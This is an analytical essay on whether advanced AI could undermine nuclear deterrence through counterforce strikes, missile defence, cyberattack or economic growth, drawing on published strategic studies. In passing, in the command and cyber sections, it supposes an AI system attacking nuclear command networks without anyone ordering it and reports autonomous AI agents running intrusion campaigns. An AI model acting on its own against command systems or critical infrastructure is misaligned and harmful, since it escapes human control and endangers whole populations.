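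If two warheads have a 96% chance of destroying a silo, an attack on China's roughly 320 desert silos would use 640 warheads and leave about 13 silos intact. A third warhead per silo would raise the chance to about 99% and leave two or three intact. These estimates assume that Chinese silos are as strong as Russian ones and that warheads fail independently. Planners used to assign no more than two warheads to each silo because the first explosions could destroy warheads that arrived later, but Press argues that greater accuracy has largely solved that problem.

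More accurate missiles also let an attacker use smaller warheads. The distance at which an explosion destroys a hardened target grows with the cube root of the explosion's yield, so a missile that lands twice as close needs only an eighth of the yield. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that future missiles could use warheads so small that a disarming strike would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Pimpale worries that this would weaken the nuclear taboo, the moral aversion that has helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons.

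AI adds less to this step than to the others. Most of the improvement in accuracy came before modern AI, and Lieber and Press noted in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons* that the underlying technologies are within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan.

The defender's main response is to launch on warning. Pimpale's earlier essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response. China's new warning satellites would leave its leaders about six minutes to decide. China can also leave some of its new silos empty, so that an attacker that did not know which ones held missiles would have to waste warheads hitting them all.

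### Mobile launchers and bombers

Russia and China put some of their missiles on large trucks. In peacetime most of these trucks sit in known garrisons, where they are as easy to hit as silos and have less protection. In a crisis they drive off and hide in tunnels or under bridges or netting, moving in short bursts at night or under cloud cover. During the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, even though it controlled the air.

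This is the step where AI seems most likely to help an attacker soon. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects far more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI is already good at picking out a known type of vehicle from a mass of images, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. An attacker may not need a launcher's exact location, because it could bombard the whole area where the launcher might be. AI would help by shrinking that area until the attacker had enough warheads to cover it.

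The defender can enlarge the area again. A launcher that can drive 10 kilometres between the last sighting and a warhead's arrival could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres. If it drives twice as fast, the circle is four times as large, though a truck that has to stay on roads can reach only part of it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed with Winter-Levy, listed other cheap measures, such as covering roads with netting and building decoys. If 100 real launchers move among 300 convincing fakes, the attacker has to track and hit 400 vehicles. In a war the defender could also shoot at the satellites, although destroying them could look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

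The defender can use these countermeasures without AI as good as the attacker's, but it needs warning, because netting and decoys do little for trucks still in their garrisons. Pimpale's earlier essay therefore treats a surprise attack in peacetime as the most feasible kind.

Bombers depend even more on warning to survive. A state that expects an attack can scatter them, hide them or keep some in the air, but a surprise attack would destroy most of them even without AI.

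### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Modern missile submarines make very little noise, and commercial shipping keeps making the ocean louder. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

An attacker would have to find only a few missile submarines. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of five submarines at sea, it would have a 77% chance of destroying all five. But missing one submarine is much worse than missing one silo. By January 2026 estimates, Russia has an average of 54 warheads per missile submarine, and China has 12.

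AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are too faint to be much use separately, such as sound, a steel hull's disturbance of the local magnetic field, and the slight wake a submarine can leave on the surface. Pimpale expects a large constellation of radar satellites to look for wakes, while other satellites use lasers to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface. Wakes are detectable only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Both methods would reveal a submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it between sightings.

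Winter-Levy thinks finding a rival's submarines would take an enormous number of drones. If each could watch 100 square miles, an attacker would need 100,000 of them to cover ten million square miles, and submarines can hide in a larger area of ocean than that. Today's drones have limited endurance and struggle to communicate without revealing their position. Some would have to work in waters that the rival's navy patrols. The rival could jam them, or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home and guard them with their own sensors and drones. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

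But submarines have been vulnerable before. Lieber and Press report that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow seas to reach the open ocean, and the Soviet navy was slow to fix the problem. According to Pimpale's earlier essay, a secret American study concluded in 1983 that under generous assumptions a new missile, the MX, might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. So for a few years the United States may have been closer to a disarming capability than most people realised. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy had an advantage but thinks it was never enough for a splendid first strike. Even if the Navy had trailed every submarine, the Soviet Union could have launched its silo-based missiles on warning.

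If submarines did become easy to detect at sea, states could keep them in lakes instead. The political scientist Andrew Lim has suggested Lake Superior for the United States, Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China, where enemy ships and submarines could not follow.

### Cutting off command

An attacker might stop the order to use nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. US nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, technological change has made these systems especially vulnerable. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts, but it would not help much against the deepest bunkers, some of which are about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit.

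Cyberattack is the most uncertain part of the debate, because outsiders know little about the networks and AI has become very good at finding software flaws. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example, but thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system outright. An intruder would be more likely to confuse or delay it. Even a short delay could help an attacker whose missiles arrive in ten minutes.

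Defenders have several advantages against a cyberattack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear weapons are simple machines by modern standards and have no network connection that would let an attacker hack them directly. The systems that transmit orders are more exposed, but governments can keep them apart from other networks, use several kinds of software and defend them with their own AI. The attacker also can't safely test its malware on the real network, because the victim may think a nuclear attack has begun. It can test on a copy, but the results will be only as reliable as its knowledge of a very secret system.

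Silencing the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the captain what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains that, in most accounts, Perimeter would look for signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Researchers still disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

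If states feared an AI-assisted attack on their leaders, Goldstein and Salib expect that more of them would adopt such systems or let more officers order a launch. Either step would make retaliation more certain but increase the danger of an accidental or unauthorised war.

Putting AI into warning systems carries a similar risk. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there have been almost no real ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. An officer who trusted the machine more might have passed the warning on. Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take such risks with AI when they are confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. A state that weakens a rival's confidence in that survival may therefore make accidental war more likely, even if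 it never becomes able to disarm the rival.

An AI system could also launch a cyberattack on nuclear command without anyone ordering it to. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese specialists warned that such an attack could leave Washington or Beijing with only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible.

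### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defence is the last step, and how well it works determines how effective the earlier steps must be. In an earlier essay, Pimpale calls it the part that makes the scheme viable and describes current defences as grossly inadequate. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each incoming missile would raise the chance of stopping it to 96%, but the interceptors would run out after eleven missiles, and the chance of stopping all eleven would be about 63%. An attack that destroyed 95% of Russia's deployed warheads would still leave about 90.

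Interceptors have to hit objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, within the half hour or less that a missile takes to arrive. AI could predict their paths more accurately, speed up decisions and perhaps help to design lighter and cheaper interceptors. It might also get better at telling warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn from what rivals reveal, and Winter-Levy expects them to stage misleading missile tests. Radar is also improving. According to press reports, a new type of semiconductor has made American naval radars 35 times more sensitive, so a few ships could help to defend an area as large as the United States.

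The risk also depends on whether the defence's failures are correlated. If each warhead independently has an 80% chance of being stopped, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five surviving warheads gets through. If the defence instead stops every warhead 80% of the time and none the other 20%, that chance falls to 20%, but all five get through when it fails. A new decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others, so a defence that performs well in tests could still fail completely.

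A rival can also avoid missile defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, which makes their paths hard to predict. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon points out that nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. A state facing nearly perfect missile defences could deliver them by underwater drone or smuggle small ones into the attacker's country in advance. Smuggling would be a dangerous way to preserve deterrence, since the state could lose control of the weapons and their discovery could start a war, but an attacker could not be sure that none had been smuggled in.

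### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

The argument that deterrence is eroding began before the recent progress in AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that more accurate weapons had made hardened shelters less protective and that better sensors were making concealment harder. They thought rich states could still protect their nuclear weapons, but weaker states with small arsenals would struggle to. Carr and MacDonald of MIT replied that improvement in many technologies does not amount to a dramatically new era, and that Lieber and Press would need much stronger evidence to show that arms races had become nearly inevitable.

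Pimpale also argues that cost, rather than any law of physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. Like Jervis's account of arms races, his argument depends on how much it costs to counter a weapon compared with the weapon itself, which he calls the cost-exchange ratio. If AI cut the price of the interceptor needed to stop a $1 million missile from $10 million to $100,000, the advantage would shift from the missile to the defence. Pimpale thinks a country with a large lead in AI could reach this point by the mid-2030s. His earlier essay imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, paid for out of a normal superpower defence budget.

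He supports the estimate with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. Nearly all of that is office work that AI might do. But even if AI did all of it for free, 31 to 51% of the companies' costs would remain, so their products would be only two to three times cheaper. Making them ten times cheaper would also require cutting production costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths.

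Pimpale answers that many expensive components are cheap to make, and their price mostly reflects design and testing. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This is a good argument for components that are now made in small numbers. It is weaker for 100,000 interceptors, because a production run of that size would spread the design costs thinly even without AI. The remaining cost would be mostly materials, factory work and launches into orbit. AI could lower those costs too, but Pimpale's figures don't show by how much.

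The cost ratio also depends on what the rival builds. Suppose a decoy costs $20,000 and the defence cannot tell it from a warhead. The rival can then force the defence to use a $100,000 interceptor on each decoy, which gives the cost advantage back to the rival. Pimpale's case is strongest if AI can tell decoys from warheads as well as solve the problem of manufacturing interceptors.

### What an attacker cannot know

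Edward Geist of RAND, in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, makes the main technical argument against the idea that AI will expose every hidden weapon. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, distinguishes two parts of that argument. One is that sensor data can be wrong, because instruments fail and enemies plant false evidence. To decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is doing, and more data of the same doubtful quality can't provide that theory.

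The other part comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. If satellites find ten vehicles and each could be a launcher or a decoy, there are 1,024 possible combinations. With 100 vehicles there are about 10^30, too many for any computer to check one by one. Extra sensors rule out some combinations, but each new piece of data also has to fit with all the others. Geist argues that in hard cases the work grows faster than computing power can, so the answer could come too late for a general to use.

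Lin agrees with most of this but notes that the result applies to the worst cases, and real battlefields may usually be easier. Approximate answers can also take much less work than perfect ones. Press objects more directly, arguing that machine learning is best at finding faint patterns in noisy data and will improve as it gets more data on submarines and launchers. Winter-Levy, who otherwise sides with Geist, was not sure he would go as far as calling the problem unsolvable.

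The objections would be decisive in an ordinary battle, where finding 90% of the enemy's vehicles is a great success. But a disarming strike needs something close to 99.9%, and the defender will deliberately try to create the worst cases. Geist's mathematics therefore shows why success at finding tanks is weak evidence that a state could find every missile, though it doesn't prove that such a strike is impossible. Overconfidence about this isn't new. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth.

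Fearon is more concerned with testing. The attack would involve thousands of steps and would have to work the first time, against an enemy that would not behave as it had in peacetime. Air traffic control is also very complicated, but it runs every day, so engineers can fix what goes wrong. A superintelligent system could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on untested assumptions, so the attacker could not tell whether a predicted 99% chance of success was right. Lalwani wondered whether the president would believe officials who told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

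Fearon also argues that no intelligence could break the laws of physics or predict a general who chose between plans by tossing a coin in private. He complains that debates about superintelligence often have no such limits. For example, one person suggests that AI could hack the command network, another replies that the owner could disconnect it, and the first then suggests that AI could brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among anyone's five biggest problems if AI could do it.

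This reply works against the most extreme scenarios but doesn't settle the more modest one, in which AI makes sensors, drones and interceptors much better and cheaper. Fearon accepts that AI could reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation. He predicts that the target would respond with countermeasures and thinks a deliberate attack in the meantime is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

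Press notes that even sceptics about AI accept that commanders will become less confident that their own forces would survive an attack. An attacker might doubt that it could destroy all of its rival's weapons, while the rival might be just as unsure that any would survive. Deterrence could then hold, but both would still have strong reasons to build more weapons and keep them on higher alert.

### Could AI advance faster than the defences against it?

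Nearly all the reassuring arguments assume that the threatened state has time to respond. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. If AI went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, a rival's forces could be exposed for a time. A slower advance could have the same effect if the rival's bureaucracy adapted slowly enough.

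In an earlier essay, Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could build a disarming capability in two to five years. The target could develop countermeasures, but the attacker would design answers to them faster. Pimpale concedes that at some point better AI would stop speeding up the work, because engineers would still have to wait for the results of physical experiments. How long a state could keep such a lead is a separate question.

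Some of these steps are more likely than others to take a rival by surprise. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would take years to build and launch, and everyone could see them. A fleet of underwater drones would also be hard to hide. But a state could improve the software that reads its existing satellite pictures overnight, and its rivals might never find out. A sudden advance would therefore threaten mobile launchers first. The target's submarines and the attacker's lack of a missile shield would still protect the target for some time, though a state with few submarine warheads, such as China, would have the least protection.

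A government that had the technology would still have to test it, rewrite its plans, train people and persuade a leader to risk the country's survival on it. Winter-Levy expects these steps to lag behind the technology by an unpredictable amount of time. The target could use this delay to put its mobile launchers on the road and send more submarines to sea, which would take only days and would not require AI as good as the attacker's.

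### What governments believe and do

Nuclear powers have rarely accepted the view that a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Press observes that nearly all of them have tried to make retaliation certain, and that even China, long the main exception, is now trying to do so.

Chinese studies reviewed by the *New York Times* suggest that Beijing now worries about AI. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, reports that two military institutes published an analysis this year of the danger that AI could amplify false data. Other studies look at how AI could help Chinese ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past enemy defences. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China thinks AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive. The American lead in advanced chips adds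 to the concern.

These studies are good evidence of what Chinese researchers fear, but Noude stresses they don't show that AI can already find China's missiles, especially the mobile and hidden ones. The review contains no official statement from the Chinese government. Military researchers in any country have reasons to emphasise threats, and some of the studies may describe American abilities that don't exist.

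China is nevertheless acting as if its missiles need more protection. Besides building the desert silos, it tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. According to the *New York Times*, fear of American AI could also make China less willing to limit its arsenal.

The United States is working on several of the technologies that worry China. Pimpale writes that the country plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028 and is pursuing interceptors in space under its Golden Dome missile defence programme. The interceptors revive the idea behind Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that the government abandoned because of its cost. Winter-Levy mentioned that a national defence that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Chinese planners, however, might see a defence that could stop a few dozen missiles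 as a way to intercept those that survived an American first strike.

Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a warhead across an ocean, beyond the reach of missile interceptors. Fearon thinks that Russia's concern about American defences and the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contributed to the project. Russia has spent years on this response even though the American system, with 44 interceptors, could not stop even a tenth of Russia's deployed warheads.

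## Could a state dominate its rivals without disarming them, through conventional force, cyberattack, growth or fusion?

A state that can't destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons might still try to overpower them by other means. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for what a state would have if AI gave it a weapon that could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. The paper's examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and a new generation of drones. It uses "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that would also overcome a rival's nuclear weapons.

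According to an essay in Lawfare, a country with AGI could set the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to work on its enemies' cyberdefences. It might then be able to win a war immediately, perhaps against all other countries. But the essay also raises the question of what would happen if the losing side could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The main difficulty with subnuclear dominance is that a country that had lost its power, water and hospitals to a cyberattack might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs, but the Aztecs could not strike back at Spain.

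### Crises as auctions

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is.

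Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 5 to the stronger state and 25 to the weaker one, and that a nuclear war would cost each of them 100. Standing firm is worthwhile for the stronger state only if the chance of war is below about 5%, because 5/(5 + 100) is 0.048. The weaker state can accept a risk of up to 20%. If both sides know this, the stronger state should back down first, however large its army is.

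Fearon's example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it can't safely invade and hasn't been able to make Kim Jong Un stop developing nuclear weapons. Kim probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

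North Korea also survived for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006. Its artillery threatened Seoul, and China, which had fought to save it in 1950, remained its ally. North Korea's example shows that a poor nuclear state can resist a rich one, but not how much of its protection comes from the bomb.

The auction also makes partial progress towards a disarming strike more valuable than it seems. If missile defences cut the stronger state's expected loss from 100 to 20, the risk it can accept rises from about 5% to 20%, the same as its rival's. The stronger state still could not attack safely, but it could bargain much harder. A conventional army alone can't raise the risk a state can accept in this way, because it doesn't reduce the damage from retaliation.

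Real leaders don't know how far their rivals will go, and they have reason to exaggerate how far they would go themselves. Two governments that each expect the other to back down may keep escalating until a war starts. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons leave room for coercion, intense competition and even war, but generally limit how far one nuclear state can coerce another.

### What could a dominant state still take?

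Below that limit, a dominant state could seek gains that its rivals would not risk a nuclear war to prevent, such as land at the edge of their interests. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and thinks the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might make similar gains even against a nuclear power. China, for instance, might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

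If an attacker seized land quickly, the defender would have to start a larger war to get it back. The attacker could also take a little at a time. If a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad for the defender as losing one district, that district alone justifies a risk of less than 1%. An attacker could take twenty such districts in turn, each too small to fight over. The defender's best answer is to treat the first loss as a sign of more to come, and to station troops where an attacker can't avoid fighting them.

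Conventional victory may also be harder than talk of wonder weapons implies. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose, because its opponents can make themselves unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can use either of two roads and the defender has enough troops to block only one. If the defender chooses by a secret coin toss, even the cleverest possible attacker will pick the blocked road half the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble of this kind. An AGI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been risky, because the French and British might have cut off and surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner.

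Speed is a more promising advantage, since AI could direct swarms of drones faster than any human staff. But in Ukraine each new drone has led to new jamming equipment and more netting. Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target, so the army using it would need constant replacements, and its success would depend on factories as well as software. Fearon thinks that once several countries have AGI, it will probably help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them.

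These arguments are strongest when the two sides are close to equal. They are less reassuring for the more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons, many of which also have weak armed forces. A dominant state could probably defeat most of them, unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to risk nuclear war to defend them.

Governing a country is a different problem from defeating it. The United States won quickly in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not establish the governments it wanted, and Weisiger points out that this was not for lack of military strength. AI propaganda might strengthen resistance if people learned to dismiss every message that suited the occupier. But the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan relied on foreign soldiers and local informants. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and an occupier with such a system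 might need far fewer people. The American failures are therefore weaker evidence about an occupation that machines could carry out.

A leading state may find allies and markets the easiest gains to make, because no nuclear power is likely to threaten war over losing a customer. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such chips to become a basis of national power, since they turn capital into labour. A country that controlled most of them could offer access to governments that took its side and deny it to others. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states are trying to strengthen their own chips, data centres, energy or talent to avoid depending on the United States or China.

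### Cyberattack

A cyberattack is the most plausible way to do enormous damage to a nuclear power without firing a shot, and the first large body of evidence on attacks run mostly by AI appeared in 2026. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports an FBI warning of 5 December that such campaigns had been hitting governments, police forces and critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. A human operator sets a goal, and the software divides it into steps, carries them out and chooses what to do next, often against many targets at once. In the campaigns investigators have documented, people still chose the targets.

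Two campaigns linked to China give an idea of the scale. In one, Microsoft found that a group's AI agents had tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation. In the other campaign, the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 200 targets, including foreign ministries on several continents. The attackers planted malware at nine of them.

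The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, thinks attackers are using the same techniques against the same weaknesses, only faster and against more organisations at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reached a similar view, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. It has seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses were new, the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. Some caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

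Cyberattacks have so far only worn opponents down. Getting into nine ministries or companies out of 200 is a good result for espionage, but a disabling strike would have to hit most of a country's vital systems at once and keep them down. Russia has had strong reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine since 2022, yet Weisiger observes that it has never managed to disable Ukrainian society as a whole.

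An attacker could save up its footholds and use them all on one day, but defenders keep finding them. Suppose that each month it gains ten and loses 5% of those it already has. The total grows quickly at first but levels off at 200, where the attacker loses ten a month and gains ten. If AI lets the attacker gain 100 a month, the limit rises to 2,000. If AI also helps defenders find half of the footholds each month, the limit falls back to 200. The threat of a disabling strike therefore depends on whether AI speeds up intrusion more than detection.

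AI probably helps cyberattackers more than defenders at present. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). A defender whose AI makes a mistake can shut down its own network, while an attacker may lose only one target. But software companies are using AI to repair flaws at a record rate. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had more than a thousand repairs in one month, according to Martin's report on the NCSC's annual review, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026).

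Rapid repair can also make a crisis less stable. A state that has found a secret flaw in its rival's power grid can't be sure the flaw will still be there next month. The faster the rival repairs its systems, the stronger the reason to attack before the flaw is fixed.

The attacks of 2026 are also poor evidence of what a major power could do in a war. Most used cheap, widely available tools, and a government would keep its best weapons secret until it needed them. On 1 December the NCSC announced a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had solved the hardest practice network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. The result weakens the view that AI attacks are just a faster way of using old weaknesses. Breaking into one practice network is still much easier than disabling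 thousands of real ones at once while their owners fight back.

A cyberattack could be most useful in support of an invasion. Fearon thinks that if both sides can break into each other's military networks, neither will trust its own equipment, which could make both a little more reluctant to start a war. But if one side could clear its own systems of intruders while disabling the other's sensors and communications, its conventional forces would have a great advantage, at least briefly. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. The victim would eventually restore its systems, so the attacker would have to take what it wanted before then.

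A government will also not always know that it is under attack. In November a series of outages hit Microsoft and several US agencies, including the National Security Agency. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, but the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). During a confrontation between nuclear powers, leaders might have only hours to judge whether similar outages were an attack.

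### Outgrowing everyone else

Economic growth is the slowest route to dominance, but it would not require the leading state to attack anyone. Its speed depends on the gap between growth rates. If two economies start level, and one grows at a rate *g* and the other at *h*, the first becomes ten times as large after

ln(10) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)) years.

The table gives the results when the slower economy grows at 3%. In the last column, a country starts with a quarter of world output, roughly America's share, and the rest of the world grows at 3%.

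| Leader's growth rate | Years to a tenfold gap from parity | Years to go from 25% to 50% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 35 | 17 |
| 6.8% | 64 | 30 |

The bottom row is based on a RAND growth model for 2025 to 2045, in which embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. If one state grew at 6.8% a year while its rival grew at 3%, its economy would roughly double relative to the rival's over the 20 years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but the rival would have decades to respond. Only growth of around 30% a year would transform the balance of power within a couple of presidential terms.

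Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that growth could become faster than that and keep accelerating. Today an economy can't quickly turn extra output into more adult workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, it could use its extra output to build more of them, and they would produce the output to build still more. In the simplest version of the argument, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so larger economies grow faster.

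For example, suppose two economies of size 2 and 1 don't trade or copy each other, and are initially growing at 4% and 2% a year. After 20 years the larger is six times as big as the smaller, and after 24 years it is 26 times as big. In year 25 the equation gives it infinite output, which is impossible, so the equation can describe only part of the growth path. It doesn't show whether limits on land, materials or energy would stop the acceleration before one country had pulled far ahead.

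Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States had 25% of world output and cut itself off, the other 75% could trade among themselves and grow faster. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison is generous to the United States, because Britain started with only a few per cent of world output and never came near half. However, the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

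Persistent differences in growth can produce large gaps. Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about one twenty-fifth now, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. But the gap took more than two centuries to grow fivefold, a difference in growth of only about 0.7% a year. Japan and China, meanwhile, grew much faster than the leading economies for decades by adopting technology developed elsewhere.

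The main reason to doubt explosive growth is that some kinds of work may be hard to speed up. Suppose AI can do half the work in an economy at no cost, and people and machines move to the other half. Output can then at most double, because the other half still needs doing. Growth of 30% a year for ten years would raise output almost 14-fold. Automation alone could achieve that only if AI took over about 93% of all work, including building, mining and transport. Forethought assumes that robots will do physical work too, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

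Foreign supply chains are another bottleneck. No country can make advanced chips alone without a large loss of productivity, and the world's factories, workers and raw materials are mostly outside whichever country leads in AI. Forethought supposes that suddenly ending trade might cut every country's output to a third. At 30% annual growth, the leading country would need about four years to recover. If its output doubled every year, it would need about 19 months, and it might accept that delay for permanent dominance. It could also avoid the sudden loss by reducing trade with its rivals gradually.

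The leading state's own companies would also be an obstacle. They could make a fortune by selling AI to a German manufacturer, for example, which would then build the new robots in Germany. Forethought thinks one country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if its government made a concerted effort to stop such sales. It thinks the most likely to try would be an alliance of democracies or a small group that had seized power.

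An alliance would also risk splitting later. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to start. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold the alliance together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could prevent a split.

A comment on the essay's LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, goes further, claiming that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months. This assumes that nobody attacks the country or imposes a very strong trade embargo, but rivals who believed the prediction would have good reason to do one or the other.

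Suppose a country did achieve a tenfold lead in output. If it and its rival each spent 3% of output on their armed forces, the leader's military budget would equal 30% of the rival's whole economy. The rival could not match its ships, aircraft or drones. It might still be able to afford nuclear retaliation, because in Jervis's figures the United States spent less than 1% of national product on deterring a direct attack in the 1970s. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, as in Pimpale's example, the leader would have to outspend the rival ten to one just to keep up with its missiles. Growth becomes much more dangerous to a nuclear rival if defence also becomes cheaper relative to attack.

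### Would fusion make a difference?

Fusion power is sometimes suggested as a different kind of economic breakthrough. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does, and the fuel would be cheap and plentiful. Hydrogen bombs have used the reaction since the 1950s, so a fusion power station would add only electricity.

At the end of 2025, no fusion machine had supplied electricity to a grid. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy from a controlled fusion reaction than it had put into the fuel. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the reaction released 3.15, but firing the lasers took about 300. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems was building a test machine, SPARC, in Massachusetts. In 2025 it planned to show a net energy gain in 2027 and open a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia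 in the early 2030s. China was building a comparable machine, BEST, in Hefei, and planned to finish it in 2027. Neither the United States nor China had an obvious lead that could frighten the other.

Even if fusion succeeded completely, its effect on the economy would be modest. Americans spend roughly $500 billion a year on electricity, a little under 2% of national output. Slightly more than half of that pays for generation, and most of the rest pays for the grid. If fusion made generation free, the direct saving would be about 1% of output.

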